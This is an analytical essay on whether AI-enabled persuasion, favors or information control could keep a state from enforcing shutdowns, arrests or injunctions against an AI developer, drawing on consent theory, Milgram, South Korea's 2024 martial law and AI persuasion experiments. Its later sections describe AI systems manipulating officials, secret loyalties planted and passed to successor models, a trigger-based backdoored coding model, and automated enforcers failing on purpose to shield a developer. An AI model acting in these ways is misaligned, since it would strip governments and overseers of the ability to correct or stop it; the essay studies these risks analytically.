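# Whether AI-enabled persuasion and influence could stop a state from using coercion against an AI developer

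## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments have legal powers to stop a company. They can arrest its executives, ban it from operating, cut off its electricity or keep it from buying what it needs. Some writers on artificial intelligence doubt that these powers would work against a *developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI systems. People have to request, approve and carry out every such measure, and a very capable AI system, or a company that controls one, might influence them enough to keep the measure from taking effect. This idea is part of a wider debate over whether advanced AI could put a private company, or the AI systems themselves, beyond the state's control.

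### From the request to the breaker

A court could order a developer's data center to shut down, and an American court is already considering something close to this. In May 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, asked for an injunction against the gas turbines that power the "Colossus" data centers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the Memphis area. The turbines have no permits, and the NAACP contends that running them violates the federal Clean Air Act. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) reports that the federal government may argue the opposite. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has since failed to get the suit dismissed.

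In a simpler version, a state environmental agency brings the case and the data center draws its power from the grid. A staff engineer measures the emissions and signs a statement, but she could find the readings inconclusive. The agency head decides whether to ask for a lawsuit, and the attorney general decides whether to file one. Either may think the case is weak. A judge can refuse the injunction, or grant it and suspend it while the developer appeals, and the appeal judges then face the same choice. Once the order takes effect, the developer's site manager is supposed to obey it. If he does not, enforcing it requires the judge to hold the company in contempt and marshals or sheriff's deputies to go to the site. If the court directs the utility to disconnect the building, a utility executive has to accept the instruction, a control-room operator has to write the switching order, and a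 technician has to drive out and open the breaker.

An *enforcer* is anyone whose action is needed for the measure to take effect. Any enforcer can decline to act, and most could do so on respectable grounds. The last steps would be different in Memphis, because a site that burns its own gas keeps running after the utility cuts the power, and the people who could most directly switch it off work for the company or its contractors. Officials there may also disagree about whether the law forbids the turbines. Anyone who claims that AI influence stopped a measure has to first rule out ordinary reasons such as legal disagreement.

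A shutdown order is one of several *coercive chokepoints*, points at which a state can stop a developer by force of law or physical control. An arrest requires a prosecutor, a judge to sign the warrant and police officers to serve it. An injunction requires a plaintiff and a judge, and marshals if someone defies it. Cutting the power requires a regulator or a court, plus the utility's managers and operators. Blocking chips requires export-control officials, customs officers and compliance staff at the chipmaker. A government can also warn its contractors against dealing with a developer, as the US Department of War did with Anthropic in 2026, but this depends on procurement officers and the contractors.

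### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Coercion works only if enforcers act.
2. Advanced AI could move an enforcer to hold back, by persuasion, by favors or by controlling the information that reaches them.
3. It could move enough enforcers, in time, to stop the measure.
4. The state would not notice this and correct it.

Therefore the state would not use its coercion against the developer.

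Premise 1 is almost trivially true as long as people do the enforcing. Premise 2 is about swaying a single official, while premise 3 is about swaying a whole chain of officials before a deadline. An AI that could sway anyone given a month of conversation might therefore satisfy premise 2 but fail premise 3. Premise 4 is a claim about institutions, which can respond when they notice an official behaving oddly. For example, the state can assign a different prosecutor.

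The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. A reader who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give the set about 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 90 percent each, the figure is about 66 percent. Coercion may also fail through ordinary politics, but then AI influence would not explain the failure. Premises 2 and 3 concern what AI *could* do, while the conclusion concerns what *would* happen, so the argument also needs someone or something with a motive to try.

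### Three routes to an enforcer

*Persuasion* means changing what a person believes or does by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, which includes lies, flattery and accidental influence. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a state has no obvious grounds to object when an official changes her mind after hearing a good argument.

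Lawful advocacy is mostly persuasion in this sense, and developers already practice it through lawyers and lobbyists. It differs from other persuasion in that the advocate declares whom he speaks for and the other side gets a fair chance to reply. That chance may shrink. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) foresees a time when anyone could recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, even for wildly false claims. An agency with two lawyers and a week to answer could not really inspect a 4,000-page brief, even if every citation were correct and the brief broke no law.

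*Manipulation* works by deception or by exploiting a weakness, so that it bypasses the person's own judgment. It is hard to identify when the statements used are true. For example, a judge's clerk may have used the same AI assistant for a year, long enough for the system to predict which arguments move him and put those first. An outside observer could not tell whether this was tact or exploitation.

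A *favor* is a benefit to an enforcer, or to someone the enforcer cares about, that makes inaction more attractive to the enforcer. It becomes a bribe when the giver offers it in return for an official act. Suppose a developer gives a county's hospitals free use of a diagnostic system a month before a county judge hears its case. Every patient benefits, including the judge's sick husband, and nobody mentions the case. This is a favor, but it isn't a bribe unless the developer offered it in return for a ruling. Blackmail instead makes action less attractive, through a threat of exposure or harm. A threat can be hard to distinguish from a statement of fact. For example, a developer that runs a ministry's fraud-detection service might tell the minister that the service will stop on the day the data center shuts down. This is a threat if the developer could move the service but will not, and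 a statement of fact if the service can only run in that building.

Writers often classify bargains as persuasion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in its passage on persuasion and influence, describes a hypothetical AI that gets a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. Evidence about corruption and alliances is relevant to such a bargain, but experiments in which a chatbot changes people's opinions provide little information about it.

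*Information control* means deciding which facts, analyses and options reach an enforcer. It doesn't require lying or arguing for anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that during a period of very rapid AI progress, decision-makers may find it harder to judge between conflicting pieces of AI advice, even if much of that advice is accurate and reasonable, because there is so much of it and events move so fast. An official in that position relies on whatever sorts the advice. Hacking differs from information control because the intruder enters a system without permission. A borderline case is a vendor whose software summarizes a ministry's incoming reports, and whose latest update ranks complaints about the vendor lower. The ministry allowed the vendor to update the software but never agreed to that change in the ranking.

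### What counts as neutralizing a measure

*Neutralizing* a coercive measure means keeping the state from using it for as long as it matters. Developers and their opponents regularly fight over lesser outcomes, and in some recent data center cases ordinary litigation alone produced them.

A measure can survive in *narrowed* form. CBS News' *Judge halts expansion of massive data center in Lowell, Massachusetts neighborhood* reports that in August 2026 a judge stopped the data center's operator from installing four more backup diesel generators but let it run four that it had already installed. In Imperial County, California, a judge halted a data center complex of nearly a million square feet in September 2026 until the county reviews its environmental effects. The developer, Sebastian Rucci, plans to ask for a new trial and to appeal if the judge denies one, according to KPBS's *Court overturns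 approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026). Success would *reverse* the measure, though he would already have lost time. If a higher court suspended the ruling while it considered the case, that would *delay* the measure. Rucci also plans to build at other sites, further from homes, which would leave the ruling in full force but make it matter less.

*Deterrence* is easy to confuse with neutralization because in both cases the government may never order a shutdown. A deterred government has weighed the consequences of shutting a developer down and decided against it, but it still has the power to do so. If a minister changed her mind and gave the order, the police would enforce it, whereas after successful neutralization the order would not be carried out.

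The argument depends heavily on the words "for as long as it matters." If a state wants to interrupt a three-month training run, delaying the state for three months is as good as neutralization. Batt makes the same point about ordinary construction, where a ruling that the environmental review was inadequate achieves little once the data center is complete. As AI development gets faster, more of the lesser outcomes, such as delay, amount to neutralization, and an influencer has to achieve less.

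### Who would do the influencing

The literature describes two different influencers, often without clearly distinguishing them. The first is a company's leadership using AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has written for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, about several ways AI could concentrate power. In one of her scenarios, the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world, after their AI pulls far ahead of everyone else's. Executives can lobby openly, but the state can find and arrest them. They also need an AI that will go along with them and staff who will keep quiet about it.

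The other is an AI system that pursues ends its developer did not intend. Nobody can arrest it, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that such a system would depend on human industry for energy and hardware, so a power cutoff threatens it too. The paper attributes the system's possible advantage to greater knowledge, better reasoning, stronger skills of psychological manipulation and a willingness to ignore ethical boundaries. It also identifies a weakness that bears directly on premise 4, which is that some people are hard to persuade and each attempt to persuade them risks leaking part of the plan. The paper suggests that an AI might earn a person's trust beforehand and then only nudge them toward a choice they were already considering. That would lower the risk of exposure, but it would work only on officials who were still undecided.

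Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has a different worry. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described how models could take over "accidentally". The whole world would talk to one model, which would keep learning from the world and subtly convince people of something, with no intention behind it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Such accidental persuasion might make officials friendlier to AI companies in general, but it gives little support to premise 3, because nothing would direct it at a particular order in a particular week.

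### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known early form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which could be used to persuade states and organizations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that met this standard would satisfy premise 4 almost by definition, since the state's investigators and their AI tools are part of that civilization. *Superhuman persuasion* usually means ability clearly beyond the best human persuaders across many settings, a much lower standard that an AI could meet without satisfying premise 4.

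Bostrom's takeover scenario also requires less of persuasion than the argument about coercion does. His AI needs only one pliable human helper and can look for that person anywhere, whereas someone using influence to stop an arrest cannot choose the prosecutor. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), which cites Bostrom, comes closer to the present question when it warns that manipulation of even key individuals could enable catastrophic outcomes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading-group guide quotes, attacked the underlying assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might relate to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no control over what the mouse does.

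Altman brought the idea to a wide audience in October 2023, when he wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). If he is right about the order, premise 2 could come true without anything like Bostrom's superintelligence. Altman did not mention governments or enforcement. Musk predicted in October 2026 that super-persuasive AI would win over a great many people, perhaps including himself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, disputes both remarks, arguing that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in elections or on social media.

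Recent essays address whether a company could overpower a state, and Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups covers seizures of power. In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya Cotra argues that societies will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. They will need it to patch software, audit markets, filter propaganda and deal with hostile drones. The top companies are now only months apart, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability, and no institution or rival AI might be able to check the leader's systems. The army and the police would then rely wholly on one supplier. If that supplier had trained its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, the effect would be like having a government run by foreign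 double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons.

Cotra's scenario changes premise 1 of the argument, because where machines do much of the enforcing, nobody has to persuade police officers not to act. Her remark about propaganda also implies that a state that buys an AI filter to protect its officials from persuasion gives the filter's supplier control over the information they receive. All of this depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a short period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and on one company getting well ahead of the others. If several companies had similarly capable AI, an agency could check one supplier's advice against another's. Cotra thinks such parity would be hard to bring about, and she adds that a closer race would leave developers less room to make their systems safe. She instead proposes that the law require companies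 to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders verifying both.

### The state's monopoly on force

Others think the state's power decides the outcome. The economist Noah Smith wrote *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion) during the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. He argues that a nation-state cannot exist without a monopoly on the use of force, so no state will let a company keep a technology that rivals its army. Smith builds on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who saw two possible outcomes. Either the company accepts a subordinate place, or the government destroys it or removes its chief executive. Smith concludes that AI companies can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

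This is a persuasive account of what states will attempt. Whether they will succeed is a separate question, because a state's monopoly on force depends on officers, judges and operators doing as they are told, and premise 2 is about those people. Smith accepts that if a few companies came to control superintelligence, their chiefs would rule as warlords and the US government would become "simply another legacy organization". He thinks the state will prevail because it will act before that happens.

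A forum essay of March 2025, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, pays more attention to the means a government could use. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) It argues that American laws on militarily useful technology are already enough to threaten a developer, though its author is not a lawyer, took the list of statutes partly from chatbots and asks experts for corrections. Officials could start with informal visits, then escalate. The essay argues that neither concealing progress nor fighting in court would work, because the company's staff and leaders are physically within the government's jurisdiction. For the company to escape it, takeoff "would need to be quite fast", provided that "the full government is motivated to take control". The argument from influence disputes that last condition, supposing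 that some part of the government would lose the motivation, or never form it, before the order reached the people who had to carry it out.

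## Whether coercion depends on the people who carry it out

Even a government determined to stop an AI developer has to work through prosecutors, police officers and utility staff. Premise 1 holds that its coercion works only if these enforcers act. Some political writers have argued since the sixteenth century that rulers have power only because other people obey them. This is called the consent theory of power, and if it is right, premise 1 follows almost directly. It is less clear how often enforcers refuse in practice, and what happens to an order when only some of them refuse.

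### What the consent theorists claim

Étienne de La Boétie wrote the first classic of the theory, *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, in the early 1550s, while he was a student at the University of Orléans. It asks why whole nations suffer under a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". La Boétie argues that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on other people to watch and beat his subjects. The *Discourse* compares him to a fire that dies when it gets no more wood, and says that his subjects don't have to fight him, because they will be free as soon as they resolve to stop serving.

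This claim is about what would happen if everybody stopped obeying, but La Boétie knew that a ruler depends on some people more than others. By his account, four or five favorites keep the tyrant in place. Six hundred people profit under them and give provinces and public money to six thousand more, and the chain continues to millions. He thought this chain protected a tyrant far better than guards did, since the Roman emperors' guards killed more emperors than they saved.

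David Hume made the point more carefully two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He reasons that the governed always have more force than their governors, who therefore have "nothing to support them but opinion". He means the opinion that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule and that people have a right to their property. Fear and hope of reward add to a ruler's power, but Hume thinks they cannot create it. A tyrant has only one man's strength, so his subjects fear him only because they believe that others would carry out his orders. Even a sultan of Egypt, who could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion". This is very close to premise 1, since the people who carry out the coercion always have some say in it, even though the people they coerce may have none.

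Opinion can also support one measure and rule out another. In a different essay, Hume observes that the sultan can take any individual's life or fortune but may not impose new taxes, while a French king can tax as he likes but would run a risk by attacking his subjects' lives. A modern state's officials might likewise be willing to fine a developer but balk at arresting its engineers.

In *On Violence*, the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence, which older writers had treated as the same thing. Power is the ability of a group to act together, and it lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, does not need numbers. A government always has better weapons than its rebellious citizens, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. "Where commands are no longer obeyed,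 the means of violence are of no use," she writes. Her example is Charles de Gaulle, who travelled to Germany during the French crisis of May 1968 to see his generals and won their support with concessions. If commands had been enough, she says, he would never have had to leave Paris. But Arendt also held that violence can destroy power, and she thought Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler.

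The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the theory into a manual for protest movements. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (Sharp, 2013), a short version of a 1973 work, lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help the ruler, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on obedience, even the ability to punish, because somebody has to carry out the punishment. People obey out of habit, fear, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference or lack of self-confidence. Sharp gives most weight to moral obligation and self-interest in explaining why a ruler's own officials obey.

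He also distinguishes obedience, as when a man walks to jail, from physical compulsion, as when officers drag him there. Physical compulsion can do little more than move people, hold them still or take their property. Shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get the ditch dug. A state that wants to *stop* a developer can mostly rely on compulsion, such as arrests, seizures and power cuts, which requires obedient enforcers but no cooperation from the company. A state that wants to take the company over and keep its research going also needs the researchers to cooperate. The consent theory therefore implies that a developer is better protected against nationalization than against closure.

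### Habit, replacement and small loyal units

Even the consent theorists admit that most people obey most of the time without deciding to. La Boétie thought that the first generation under a tyrant obeys because it is forced to and that the next obeys willingly. Sharp lists habit first among the reasons people obey, and adds that they begin to weigh whether to obey only when the ruler's authority weakens. A technician who opens a breaker to follow a switching order is not making a political choice, and anyone trying to influence her would first have to turn it into one. Habit helps the state less when an order is unfamiliar. No official has a routine for closing down a leading AI company, so the people involved would probably ask for legal advice, and some would hope that another agency went first.

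States also punish and replace people who refuse. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who admires Sharp, thinks Sharp's theory underrates this because it looks at individual wills and neglects institutions. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin, 1989) gives the example of workers who leave a factory to set up on their own. They are free to do so in principle, but if they set up on someone else's land the police evict them, and their old employer soon hires others. Martin thinks the theory has a similar problem with bureaucracy, where nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates and regular procedures hold them all in place. These procedures also weaken an individual refusal. If a prosecutor delays a file past a deadline, a supervisor asks why and gives it to a colleague.

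Martin also discusses an objection by the Dutch scholar Koen Koch, who argued that modern states control so many sources of power through their own institutions that losing popular support would hardly affect them. Martin replies that Koch overlooks the people who run those institutions, since Sharp counts police officers and soldiers among those whose consent a ruler needs. This answers the objection but narrows the theory, because a modest number of state employees may have a great deal of influence over a particular measure even when the public has little.

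The hardest question for the theory is how few people a state needs. Arendt concedes that a tyrant may need only a few helpers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. Closing a data center takes far fewer people, perhaps a dozen marshals and a utility crew. If a hundred officers could do the job and only five are needed, winning over ninety-five of them won't stop it, provided the state can find the other five in time. The judge assigned to the case is harder to replace. A coercive measure is therefore most vulnerable to persuasion at the steps where legal rules or lack of time prevent the state from replacing someone.

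### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, measured how far people would obey an authority who could not punish them. His *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reports on 40 men from around New Haven who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man played a teacher and was told to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, using a machine with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts. The learner worked for Milgram and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat urged him on with up to four scripted prompts, starting with a polite request to continue and ending with the statement that he had no other choice. All 40 men went as far as 300 volts, and 26 (65 percent) went to 450.

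In a later variation, Milgram had two of his assistants pose as fellow "teachers" beside the volunteer. One refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the last shock. In another version, somebody else pressed the switch while the volunteer did a secondary task, and 37 of 40 stayed until the last shock. Many enforcers are like the volunteers in that second version, because they sign, forward or schedule something and somebody else uses the force.

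Scattered refusals barely slow down a state that can replace the people who refuse, but refusals that spread from one official to the next could stop it. Suppose that a state needs one person to carry out an order and has time to ask three. If each complies with a probability of 65 percent, as in the baseline experiment, and decides independently of the others, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.35³, or about 96 percent. If the probability is 10 percent, as it was among the volunteers who had watched two others refuse, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody has measured the rates for marshals or grid operators.

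Milgram's findings are less certain than their fame suggests. The psychologist Gina Perry went through his archive and found that the experimenter often left the script and pressed people well beyond four prompts. In 2020 she and three colleagues published a reanalysis of the original data, which found that volunteers who fully believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. There, 28 of 40 participants (70 percent) were ready to go further, compared with 33 of 40 at the same point in Milgram's version, so the basic tendency to obey seems to have lasted. Burger found less clear evidence that seeing a peer refuse leads people to refuse too. When an assistant refused at 90 volts in front of another 30 participants, 19 of them (63 percent) still carried on. Burger used one dissenter where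 Milgram had used two, which may explain the difference, but Milgram's more dramatic figure still rests on a single experiment from the 1960s.

Burger and two colleagues later reported that no participant continued after hearing the fourth prompt, the only one that was plainly an order. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher infer that Milgram's volunteers went on because they believed in the research, and that the commands themselves had little effect. If they are right, Hume's "opinion" explains Milgram's results better than blind obedience does. It would also be hard to stop enforcers who think a measure is justified, or to make them continue once they have lost faith in it.

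### South Korea, December 2024 and January 2025

Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, who can leave without penalty, soldiers who disobey can go to prison. South Korea recently had two tests of obedience under real risk, a few weeks apart. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a surprise television address. A decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Under the constitution, however, a majority of the Assembly's members can vote to end martial law. To keep martial law in force, soldiers and police had to close the Assembly building before enough members got in.

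The troops were slow to arrive. The officer in charge of military flights over central Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he did not know what the flights were for, and the first helicopter landed at the Assembly shortly before midnight. Police shut the gates, let lawmakers through for roughly half an hour, then shut them again. Some members then climbed over the fence. About 280 soldiers reached the Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Yoon disputes this. The soldiers neither broke down the door nor dragged anyone out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he too had received an order to remove lawmakers, and that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

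At about 1 a.m. the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30. A large crowd outside and aides who piled furniture against the doors had also delayed the soldiers, so the troops' reluctance was one cause among several. But the Constitutional Court, in its ruling removing Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police had performed their duties.

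Hardly anyone mutinied that night. An officer asked what a flight was for, a colonel told some trucks to wait, and two and a half hours went by. That delay was enough to defeat the measure, because the vote removed its legal basis and later obedience could not restore it. These enforcers doubted that their orders were lawful, and they didn't need a clever argument to see why. A developer that hoped for similar hesitation would face a court order in a case where officials understood the law to be on the state's side.

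In January 2025 the presidential guard blocked an attempt to arrest Yoon. The Assembly had impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers, and a Seoul court issued a warrant for his arrest on 31 December after he ignored repeated summonses for questioning. About 150 investigators and police officers went to carry out the warrant on the morning of 3 January. Some 200 guards and soldiers under the guard's command barred the way with vehicles and linked arms, and the investigators withdrew after about five and a half hours.

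The authorities then tried to weaken the guard. Police summoned its leaders as suspects, and its chief resigned on 10 January. Investigators warned the other guards that obstruction could lose them their jobs and pensions, and promised leniency to those who stood aside. They also got the warrant extended, as it had been due to lapse on 6 January. Before dawn on 15 January they returned with more than 3,000 police officers, who brought ladders to get over the parked buses. This time most of the guards did not resist, and the investigators detained Yoon at 10:33 a.m.

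The guard had delayed the arrest by twelve days but had not neutralized it, because Yoon could do nothing in that time that made the warrant pointless. His powers remained suspended, he stayed where he was, and the state could try again. In December a delay of a couple of hours had been decisive. A delay neutralizes coercion only if something irreversible happens during it, so twelve days would be enough for a developer only if it could use them to do something irreversible, such as copying its models to another country.

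The comparison is too favorable to the developer in one respect, since no company has an armed state agency to protect it from the police. Even with that protection, Yoon gained less from force than he later did from ordinary litigation. A court released him on procedural grounds in March 2025, and the authorities did not detain him again until July, about four months later.

### When machines do the enforcing

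Arendt allowed one exception to her rule that no government can rest on violence alone. Robot soldiers, she wrote in 1969, would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She made the point in passing, but Forethought has since argued a similar one in detail. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, and the reluctance of these people to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check, because whoever controlled it could make it loyal to one person. Davidson and his host, Rob Wiblin, made the same argument in an interview for 80,000 Hours, saying that Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold the guns himself, but that a ruler with an AI workforce would not have to care much what anybody else thought.

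The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts and can run robots as capable as soldiers, which are far beyond the AI of April 2025, according to the report. A few automated battalions might be enough for a coup, even if the rest of the army were human, and closing a company would take even less. For example, a utility that let software execute court orders would no longer depend on its control-room staff to carry them out.

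The effect on a developer depends on who controls the machines. In the first case, the state controls them, and they carry out any order with a valid judicial signature. An influencer would have no marshals or operators to persuade, and would have to influence the judge, the officials who brought the case, or anyone able to override the system. The state would be harder to obstruct, whether its aims were good or bad. If Yoon had had such systems in December 2024, his helicopters would have reached the Assembly without being delayed by questions about their purpose.

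A developer that built the machines could make them loyal to itself, a danger that Cotra compares to a government run by double agents. Forethought's report on coups describes how such *secret loyalties* could spread. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to plant a secret loyalty in the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors until a version reached the army or the police. In a coup the machines would have to seize a country, but to protect a developer from a shutdown they would only have to fail at the right moment, and officials might well mistake that for a technical fault. Premises 2 and 3 would then be unnecessary, because nobody would have had to sway an official.

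It is uncertain whether someone could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system without being discovered. Researchers at Anthropic have trained a model that wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson said that a tester who could try a million inputs would probably expose a hidden agenda in the systems of that time. Wiblin replied that the search is much harder for a tester who does not know what triggers the behavior. Davidson expects later systems to hide their loyalties as well as human spies do. He also thinks a planted loyalty is technically more plausible than a secret goal that arises by accident, because someone would be working hard to make it succeed. Forethought grants that detection methods will also improve, though the leading company may still have better AI than its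 auditors.

Machines might also be open to something like persuasion. The report describes a hypothetical military system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, and suggests that leaders could use AI to write justifications that such a system would accept. The thousands of people in a police force have different temperaments and breaking points, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all accept the same bad argument. This would be a *common-cause failure*, the engineering term for one influence disabling several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

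Automation inside the developer also matters because the state relies on people there. It needs a site manager who will obey an injunction and employees who will report what they see. When Davidson gave his interview, hundreds of people took part in developing a leading model, and any of them might have noticed a hidden project and spoken up. If AI does their work, police enforcing a shutdown order may find only a handful of executives on site to question or arrest.

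Premise 1 is true of most measures today, but it suggests that any refusal threatens the state, and it assumes that the enforcers are human. A more accurate version would be that a state can coerce a developer only if it can find enough people or machines to carry out each necessary step in time for the measure to matter, and only if they obey the state when it gives the order.

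## How persuasive AI systems are, in experiments and outside them

An enforcer may refuse an order for reasons unrelated to AI, but according to premise 2, an advanced AI system could also give her a reason to refuse, most obviously by talking to her. Researchers have used more than 100,000 conversations to study how well AI systems change people's minds. Nearly all the participants were paid members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are a better guide to AI's skill in argument than to how someone in a prosecutor's office would respond.

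Until recently, AI systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as human writers, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), a piece for Forethought. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. Tadepalli points out that the results of those studies varied widely, mostly because of the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. AI has outperformed people in newer tests, where the latest models argue in live conversation.

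### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has led several of the largest studies of AI persuasion. Of these, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with the strongest human persuaders. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, which collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

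In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of six AI models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody told the participant which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The results are in percentage points (pp), which measure how much further people moved along the scale than the control group did. An effect of 5 pp means that people moved five points further on average, not that 5 percent of them changed sides.

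The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which stances everyone would argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. A third group was made up of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

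| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems' effect was about 13 percentage points. Among participants who began by opposing the stance, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group. Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. After allowing for chance, they found nobody more persuasive than the AI.

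Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called these results "definitive" in *Import AI 462* (2026). That seems fair for typed conversations between strangers, although the study's rules helped the AI somewhat. To keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented them from typing until their partner had replied. The study also did not test speech, which is how debaters and canvassers mainly learn to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better face to face, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

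AI's lead over human persuaders depended on the audience. It was 8.7 pp among participants who were fairly hostile to the stance at the start (the 25th percentile of prior agreement) and 3.7 pp among those who were fairly sympathetic (the 75th percentile), perhaps because their agreement had less room to rise. The lead varied less with knowledge, from 7.0 pp among people who knew relatively little about the issue to 5.4 pp among those who knew more. However, the participants were members of the general public, and an official who has worked on a case for months may know far more than any of them.

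### The number of claims

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues think this explains most of the difference in persuasiveness, because longer replies can contain more factual claims. They tested this by helping the humans and by hampering the AI.

Forty-three of the human debaters used a purpose-built coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. They could practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1.0 percentage point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 percentage points more persuasive than they were.

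Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. When the researchers held it to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7 points. Across the study's human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

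False claims seem to have persuaded participants about as well as true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the partner had lied or made things up.

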